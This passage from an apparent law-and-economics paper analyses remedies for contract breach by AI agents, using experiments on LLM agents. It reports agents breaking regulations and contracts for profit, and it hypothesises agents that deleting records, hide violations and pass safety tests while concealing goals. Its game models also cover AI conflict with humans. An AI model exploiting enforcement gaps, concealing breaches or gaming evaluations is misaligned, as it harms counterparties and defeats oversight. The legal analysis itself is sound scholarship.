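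Under the strictest wording, five of the twelve models still complied in every trial when the small fine was added. Compliance fell by 4 to 21 percentage points in another five. Each figure comes from about 25 trials and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance. The drops for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 are much too large to be due to chance.

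More models reacted to the small fine when the instructions said only that a regulation existed, not that it required anything. The fine cut compliance from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 71% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the instructions said that following the regulation was optional, the same fine tended to have the opposite effect. It raised the share of trials in which GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified supplier from 0% to 74%. This pattern fits the idea of a fine as a price. A small fine can weaken a rule an agent would otherwise have treated as binding, but it gives the agent a reason to follow a rule it would otherwise have ignored.

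Average compliance across all three wordings and all four levels of fine ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. These averages include trials in which the instructions let the agent use any supplier, so choosing an uncertified one was hardly a violation. Under the strictest wording, the averages ranged from 77% to 100%.

Okamoto and colleagues also tried calling the fine a penalty, fee, charge or surcharge. The results are only weak evidence that commercial language makes paying seem more acceptable. At the middle level, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of trials with a "fine" and 28% with a "charge", but in 60% with a "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial.

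### Agents that ignore the cost of a fine

Many of the purchasing assistants did not behave like sanction-calculating agents, which break an obligation whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected sanction. GPT-OSS-120B mostly followed an optional rule even when the average fine was far below the saving from breaking it, while other models broke the rule even when the average fine was far above the saving.

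The clearest example comes from trials in which the instructions included a board policy telling staff to minimise purchasing costs, count fines as costs, and not let a fine stand in the way if the expected fine was less than the extra price of complying. This is close to an instruction to commit efficient breaches. With the largest fine, however, the certified supplier is the cheaper choice under the board's test. The expected cost of a $7,200 fine exceeds the $2,400 saving if the chance of paying it is more than one in three, and the instructions described the fine as likely.

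Nine of the twelve models nevertheless chose a certified supplier less than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 never did, although without the board policy they had complied in 86% and 92% of trials under the same fine and rule wording. These agents seem to have acted on the policy's emphasis on cost without working out which purchase would cost less. When a purchasing director's note authorised them to use whichever supplier made most sense, the same two models and Grok 4.1 Fast chose an uncertified one every time, however large the fine.

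News about another office could make an agent more or less likely to comply. When the request mentioned that a sister office had just been fined for a similar order, compliance at the smallest fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. The message gave that office's fine as $4,800, twice the sum in the instructions, so it made getting caught seem more likely and the fine seem larger. A note that local groups were complaining about companies without certified suppliers, which mentioned no larger fine, raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 68%.

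An urgent deadline had the largest effect. An employee wrote that the company needed the toner quickly and that both certified suppliers would take too long. With the small fine and the wording that merely reported the regulation, every model complied with the regulation in 9% of trials or fewer. The employee had in effect ruled out both lawful choices, so an agent could comply only by refusing the request. Most models still did not refuse when their instructions also told them to obey the law whatever a user asked, and only Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time.

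The agents rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent's reply mentioned the rule, the audit or the fine. A company could find most violations by reading those replies, and enforcement would become more likely if the company reported them or a court could demand the records. Okamoto and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager.

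### Contracts with no court

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies two-party contracts. In its main simulation, a customer and a caterer trade for eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in even weeks. Prices may rise and ingredients may spoil. No court enforces the contract and the parties cannot renegotiate it, but either may stop performing once the other breaches.

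Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, played both roles against a computer program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. Over 180 contracts, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically waited until the caterer had delivered everything and then withheld the last payment. This is opportunism in Posner's sense, because the customer took the whole benefit of the bargain without paying the full agreed price. The caterer lost exactly what the customer kept, so the breach was not efficient, and damages and disgorgement would be the same amount.

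Disgorgement and expectation damages differ when the caterer breaks the contract. One of the test contracts requires the customer to pay $173 of the $180 price by week 7, when the caterer still has two deliveries to make. If the caterer has no ingredients in stock, those deliveries will cost it at least $32, and it will receive only another $7. Stopping therefore saves it at least $25, and disgorgement would be based on that gain. The customer values the missing meals at $140 and keeps the last $7, so expectation damages would be based on a loss of $133.

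Sajja and colleagues describe a game in which Claude Opus 5, playing a caterer, delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that losing those payments was cheaper than performing. Claude was the first to breach in 42% of its games as caterer, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Breaking the contract did not reliably increase the caterer's profit. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned average profits of about $54 and $55, against $49 for a program that tried to keep the contract, while Gemini 3.6 Flash earned only $41. Some breaches may have been planning mistakes. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of the caterers'. But breaches were not noticeably rarer when contracts were easier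 to keep, so task difficulty is not the main explanation.

Two short additions to the instructions greatly reduced breaches. One told the agent to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. The other said that the agent was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. With additions of this kind, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

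The warning about future contracts gave no amount or probability, so the agents could not calculate the expected loss from a breach, but it still worked. A precise but small fine made some of the purchasing assistants less compliant. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot show that a vague threat is better than a precise one. By complying, agents who received both additions gave up most of their advantage as customers, and as caterers they earned substantially less than the program.

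The high rates of breach partly reflect the original instructions, which told each agent to perform the contract in a way that maximised its own profit or benefit but did not forbid it to break the contract. A person hired on those terms might also withhold the last payment if no court could order payment. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents pursue profit when nothing else constrains them than of how they would treat a contract if they were not told to maximise profit.

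The models also negotiated contracts with each other and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. Unless prompted, they did not add clauses about what should happen if something went wrong, such as a reduced payment after a short delivery. Campbell says that human businesses, too, seldom see a need to name the remedy in the contract. When the instructions encouraged such clauses, the agents included more of them, but the contracts were not much easier to keep.

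### Contract terms that make investment pay

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether contract terms that influence people also influence AI agents. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The product is worth nothing to anyone else, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000 and the seller is better off accepting than getting nothing. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the product, and the parties lose a possible gain of $4,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

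A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and then make a lower offer, the seller loses this protection, at least in theory.

People do not behave quite as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, many sellers invested even when the buyer could offer a lower price. Yao and colleagues repeated the game with two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and added a version in which the instructions merely mentioned $15,000 as a common price.

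| Terms | Should the seller invest, in theory? | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| $15,000 mentioned but not binding | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no other sale allowed | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, buyer may offer less | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents adapted the product in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a price that was only mentioned, or an option the buyer could replace with a lower offer. Under the fixed price, the buyer always refused to sign because it expected to pay $15,000 for a product worth $10,000.

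Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the $15,000 option gave people a sense of what each side was entitled to, even though the buyer could offer less. The option didn't have this effect on the AI agents. When Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents separately what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000, none offered more than $1,000.

The agents were again told to maximise profit, but removing that instruction in a further experiment did not change how often sellers invested under the strict option, under the option that allowed a lower offer, or without a contract. The agents therefore did not focus on payoffs simply because they were told to make money, although that may have been the reason in the catering games.

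The agents could also have been repeating a textbook answer, since the hold-up problem is famous. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product. Adapting the product would then only add to the seller's costs, and no seller did it. This is fairly good evidence that the agents were following the payoffs and not just a rule that an option makes investment worthwhile. But the instructions set out every payoff, which makes the calculation much easier than predicting what a court would award.

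These games do not test breach, because a buyer who lets an option lapse has not broken a promise, but they are more informative about bargaining. Every game without a binding price ended in a sale, even though buyers offered almost nothing. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, people who could sell a release often held out for more. The rules may explain part of the difference, because sellers in the AI games could only accept or reject a single offer, whereas the human participants could negotiate.

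## Whether taking gains could make a sanction-calculating AI agent keep its obligations

Yao and colleagues ran hold-up games in which AI agents followed the payoffs almost exactly. A court might therefore be able to control such an agent by changing how much a breach pays.

Suppose the manufacturer leaves the sale of its machine to an AI agent. A sanction-calculating agent subtracts the expected sanction from the profit of selling to the third party, and makes that sale if it would still earn the manufacturer more. An obligation-keeping agent also pursues profit, but it first rules out everything the contract forbids and then picks the most profitable option left.

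Sajja and Zimmermann define a similar pair for their catering contracts. Their "Rational Complier" earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, and their "Rational Exploiter" earns as much as it can from a partner that complies. The Exploiter has no sanction to subtract, because no court enforces those contracts. Since ingredients may spoil, the Complier only has to follow a plan that is likely enough to satisfy the contract.

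The manufacturer would hold 140 after selling to the third party, compared with the 10 it would earn by delivering. If *p* is the probability of enforcement and *S* is the payment a court would order, a sanction-calculating agent sells whenever 140 − *pS* is more than 10. An obligation-keeping agent delivers regardless of *p* and *S*, but it can still ask the buyer for a release in order to profit from the third party's offer.

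The behavior of an agent that keeps its obligations also depends on what the contract requires of the manufacturer. If Markovits and Schwartz are right that a seller promises either to deliver or to pay, a manufacturer that sells to someone else for 130 and pays the buyer 100 has kept the contract. The agent would then do what the theory of efficient breach recommends.

### When the two agents choose alike

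A sanction-calculating agent behaves differently from one that keeps its obligations only when breach would be more profitable than performance. Disgorgement can remove that difference only if the expected payment at least equals the gain, so a court must be able to measure the gain and recover it from someone who can pay. The payment must also reduce whatever the agent is trying to maximise. If breach and performance are then equally attractive, disgorgement works only if the agent chooses to perform.

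The table applies these conditions to the machine. Delivery earns 10 in every row.

| What happens after the sale to the third party | Result of the sale, as the agent counts it | Sanction-calculating agent |
|---|---|---|
| A court is certain to take the full 130 | 10 | Indifferent |
| A court takes the 130 half the time | 75 | Sells |
| The third party pays 110 plus data worth 20, and the court takes only the 110 | 30 | Sells |
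| The owners withdraw 120 before judgment, and the court collects the remaining 20 | 120 | Sells |
| The court takes the 130, but the agent's target leaves out legal costs | 140 | Sells |

In the last row the manufacturer loses its whole profit, as the law intends, but the agent's calculation leaves that loss out. The manufacturer told the agent to maximise the month's sales margin, and the judgment arrives two years later as a charge to the legal department. Even a clear instruction to count the sanction may not be enough, since many of the purchasing assistants tested by Okamoto and colleagues chose the cheap supplier after being given a board policy to treat fines as costs.

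Disgorgement also poses a problem because it aims to make breach and performance equally profitable, which would leave a sanction-calculating agent indifferent between them. Yao and colleagues' games show how differently agents can behave when their choice doesn't affect their payoff. Under the fixed-price contract, the buyer was going to refuse, so a seller earned nothing whether it signed or not, and every seller signed. In a later test, GPT-6.1 Sol always declined to sign as the seller when the contract would pay it nothing either way. Those choices were about signing, not performing, but they give no reason to expect that an indifferent agent will keep a promise.

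The agents differ most when nobody will detect the breach. Suppose the contract calls for a bearing that costs 8 and lasts twenty years, and the agent finds one for 2 that lasts fifteen. Both pass every test the buyer will run, and in fifteen years nobody will trace the failure to the bearing. The sanction-calculating agent fits the cheaper bearing and saves 6, while the obligation-keeping agent fits the one the manufacturer promised. No multiple of the payment would change the sanction-calculating agent's choice, because the chance of having to pay is zero.

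An agent that manages many contracts can search all of them for gaps in enforcement. Suppose enforcement works for 980 contracts out of 1,000 and the agent can tell which 20 are the exceptions. It will break those 20 and keep the rest. Its record will show 98 per cent compliance, although it broke every contract it could gain from breaking. Sanctions therefore have to be right for each breach the agent can find, not just on average.

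A sanction-calculating agent also has a reason to create opportunities to breach without being sanctioned. If deleting a delivery record would halve the chance of an otherwise certain disgorgement order for 130, the deletion would be worth 65 to the agent. An obligation-keeping agent would gain nothing from it, because it has no breach to hide.

### Liability for the firm

One response is to make the firm that uses the agent pay, without changing the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals to hold firms liable for what their AI agents do, much as employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. That doctrine covers torts. Liability for breach of contract is simpler because the manufacturer itself made the promise, so it owes the buyer a remedy whether a person or a program decided to sell the machine elsewhere.

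Holding the firm liable for the profit is practical because the firm receives the profit, usually has the money to pay and writes the agent's instructions. If it expects to lose the profit from every breach, it has good reason to include that loss in the agent's target, limit what the agent may sign or have a person check large sales. This approach also avoids the question of whether software can owe duties. It may well be enough for a buyer who has paid a solvent manufacturer for a machine and can see that it has not arrived.

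But the firm makes the same calculation as the agent, so it has no financial reason to stop a breach that is profitable after the expected sanction. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose liability, but they doubt that it is enough when the stakes are high. An AI agent's unlawful conduct may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove. Companies can arrange to have too little money to pay, and governments often have legal immunity.

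They add that a human employee has personal reasons to refuse an unlawful order. A person acting for someone else has no duty to obey such an order and is liable for carrying it out. An AI agent that cares only about its employer's interests does not fear that liability. It might even hide a violation from the employer so that the employer can honestly deny knowing about it.

That ignorance could matter under § 39, which requires a deliberate breach. A manufacturer could argue that it never decided to break the contract and that its software had no state of mind. The comments to § 39 partly help the buyer because they treat acting despite a known risk of violating someone's rights as deliberate. A firm that kept using an agent it knew tended to break contracts might meet that test. The requirement may therefore reward firms for not checking, since a firm that avoided finding out would have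 a better defence. The German rule on specific things avoids this problem because it does not depend on fault.

### Agents built to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would have developers deal with the problem when they design the agent. They distinguish two kinds of loyal agent: an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when that serves its employer and it expects to get away with it, and a law-following agent, which serves its employer only by lawful means. They compare the henchman to Holmes's bad man. They draw their alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's description of people who accept a rule as a guide to conduct without necessarily thinking it morally right.

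Under this proposal, an AI agent would have legal duties but no rights of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that company law already works similarly. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duty to it. The law tries to build obedience into a company as well as fining it for violations. For uses such as government work, O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers to show that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it.

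The proposal mainly aims to have AI agents follow the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, rather than contracts. It leaves open what to require of private firms, but suggests that law-following agents could make private contracts cheaper to enforce. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the main points without claiming a consensus.

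Extending the proposal to every contract would cause some waste. If the cost of building the machine rose to 110, an obligation-keeping agent would build it anyway. The buyer and seller would both be better off if the buyer released the seller for any price between 100 and 110, so the waste is serious only if they fail to agree on one. An agent also should not keep performing for a partner who has stopped. Sajja and Zimmermann address this with a "Rational Conditional Complier", which keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it and then protects itself.

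Contracts are often unclear, and an agent that refused every doubtful act would deliver machines even when the manufacturer was probably free to sell them elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk. They also consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, but it should not be able to count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or lying in court. A sanction-calculating agent considers whether the court will ever learn the facts, while an obligation-keeping agent considers whether a court that knew them would find a breach.

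Whether developers can build such an agent is less certain. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions the proposal on legal and technical grounds. The technical worry is serious because a test before deployment may not show how an agent will behave afterwards. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models concealed their goals during safety evaluations and appeared well behaved only while being tested. A sanction-calculating agent that recognised the test would have every reason to pass it. The test therefore has to include opportunities to breach that the agent believes nobody will notice.

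An agent that keeps its obligations can also be more profitable. Sajja and Zimmermann note that a party may do best by committing itself in advance to perform, because others will then agree to deal with it. The buyer of the machine would pay more to a manufacturer whose agent was committed to performing. Thel and Siegelman similarly argue that sellers would choose disgorgement to make their promises credible. But the buyer needs a way to verify the commitment, and a firm has not committed itself if it can quietly change the agent's instructions.

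### Giving an AI system something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider more powerful systems than the purchasing assistants. They imagine AI that matches human abilities and pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company that owns such a system would want to shut it down or retrain it. Threatening the system with damages or punishment would add no deterrence, because it already expects something at least as bad.

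Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between humans and the AI. If each leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than under peace. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that assuming different payoffs could change some of their results.

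One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for torts. An AI that can trade with people for years would have more to gain from peace, and would also have something a court could take away. A court could impose penalties in proportion to the violation, or ban the AI from certain kinds of business, as a professional body might strike off a dishonest lawyer.

Suppose the AI in the machine example sells on its own account, would gain 130 from breach, and expects another 20 contracts that will earn it 10 each. With a 50 per cent probability of enforcement, disgorgement alone costs it 65 on average, so it breaches. If the court also bans it from future business, it loses the 200 it expected from those contracts, which adds 100 to the average cost. The total of 165 exceeds the gain, so the AI delivers.

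Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how useful the violation was to the AI in becoming too powerful to govern. They reject harm as the measure because an AI might secretly improve its own abilities in breach of a rule without hurting anyone at the time. They do not propose disgorgement, which is also based on the wrongdoer's gain but takes only gains already made. They justify their harsher penalties partly by saying that a very capable system can comply more easily than a person can, but they warn that excessive penalties would make trade impossible.

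Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, made a proposal in 2011 that comes closer to disgorgement. They suggested that the law might disable an artificial agent, bar it from paid work or confiscate its assets, as courts confiscate the proceeds of crime. But confiscating all of an agent's assets could take away much more or much less than its profit from one breach.

Both ideas depend on the AI valuing what it stands to lose. They also create new ways to avoid payment. An AI that could copy itself might transfer its money to a copy before judgment. If the law treated the AI and not the manufacturer as the promisor, the manufacturer could give it 5 in assets, let it sign the contract and collect the proceeds of the sale to the third party as a fee. The buyer would then have a valid claim but could collect at most 5. Firms should therefore remain liable when AI agents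 work for them.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade gives an AI a reason to behave only as long as it would lose a lot by fighting and people still have something to offer it. A system powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses would have no reason to fear a court.

### Deposits, clauses and logs

Escrow, in which a third party holds money until someone confirms performance, removes the risk that a promisor cannot pay. In the catering simulation, a customer who had put the whole price in escrow at the start could not have withheld the last payment, but someone would still have had to confirm that the meals had arrived.

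Holding the price in escrow is not enough to protect the buyer of the machine. If the buyer gets the 90 back after a breach, the seller still has a profit of 50 from its sale to the third party. Reducing that profit to 10 would require the seller to deposit 40 of its own money as well, and to forfeit it for non-delivery. But the parties must set the deposit before they know what anyone will offer. If the third party offered 200, a deposit of 40 would leave the seller with a profit of 80. A deposit large enough for every possible offer would tie up money that the seller needs to run its business.

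Under a profit-forfeiture clause, the amount the seller owes rises with another buyer's offer. The contract could require a seller who delivers the machine to anyone else to pay the first buyer whatever it receives. It could also define which costs the seller may deduct and let the buyer inspect the accounts, which would prevent many disputes about measuring profit.

Under the rule against penalties, American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in relation to the loss. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd* (1977). A clause that makes the seller pay 130 for a loss of 100 may therefore be unenforceable. Such a clause should be safer when the loss is hard to estimate, but that is also when § 39 is most likely to apply and the buyer least needs the clause.

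English law is more permissive about agreed payments for breach. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the payment was out of all proportion to the promisee's legitimate interest in performance, and accepted that this interest can go beyond compensation. A buyer might therefore be able to secure the gains from a breach through a contract clause, even though an English court would probably refuse to order disgorgement under *Blake*.

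The parties could try to avoid the penalty rule by letting the seller sell elsewhere if it hands over the proceeds. English courts apply that rule only to sums that fall due on breach, although they look at a clause's substance as well as its wording. The payoffs would be the same as under disgorgement, but the sale would no longer be a breach, so an agent that keeps its obligations would be free to make it.

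Logs make enforcement more likely, so a smaller payment is enough to deter breach. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring AI systems to record what they use computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and share copies of the numerical weights that determine their behavior. Firms could keep similar records of what their agents bought, promised and delivered.

An agent's explanations are a useful but incomplete record. Okamoto and colleagues found that agents never mentioned the rule in 1.6% to 7.4% of their violations, depending on the model. The two models with the highest rates, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, were among the four that complied most often. A firm that chose an agent for its compliance record could end up with one whose few violations are harder to find. An agent that calculates sanctions would also have a reason to leave things out if it knew a court might read its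 explanations. Bank transfers and delivery receipts are better evidence, provided the agent cannot edit them.

Courts could instead multiply the payment to make up for breaches that escape detection, but a single multiple works badly against an agent that can judge its chances case by case. Suppose half of all possible breaches have a 90 per cent chance of enforcement and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average is 50 per cent, so a court doubles the payment. The agent can then expect to pay 1.8 times its gain for a breach in the first group but only a fifth of its gain for one in the second, so it commits only the second kind.

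O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest cancelling the legal effect of what an unlawful agent does. If an AI henchman misled a person into a bad contract, that person could withdraw from it. Agents could also refuse to deal with any agent without proof that it follows the law. These measures prevent some gains from arising, so no court has to find and value them later. They would be hard to apply to the sale of the machine, since cancelling it would hurt a third party who may have known nothing about the first buyer.

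### When the gain is a model

Some gains from AI are not monetary. A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use still has the improved model after deleting the data, and that model may have no market price that a court could order the company to pay.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, has responded to such gains by making companies delete the models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had combined millions of facial images from their photos with public datasets to develop its own technology. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. WW International and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to delete algorithms under settlements in 2022,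 over children's data, and 2023, over face recognition in shops, respectively. All three companies settled, so the orders do not establish what a court would impose on a company that resisted.

Lawyers sometimes call destroying a model "algorithmic disgorgement", but nobody receives the model. Destroying it avoids both the objection that a victim gets a windfall and the need to price the model. In these respects it is more like confiscation than an account of profits.

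Deletion can also take less or more than the company gained from the wrong. If a model has already earned 50 and would earn only another 10, deleting it leaves the company with most of the gain. If nearly all of a model's value comes from data that the company was entitled to use, deletion takes far more than the wrong produced, unless the company can cheaply retrain the model without the other data. The threat of deletion might still deter companies, because one that stands to lose an expensive model has reason to check its data first.

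A company may also have used the old model to train a new one. An order that covers only the old model would leave the new one in place, but an order that covers everything derived from the old model could include products only slightly connected to the data. A sanction-calculating agent that expected the narrower order would train the new model before the FTC could act.
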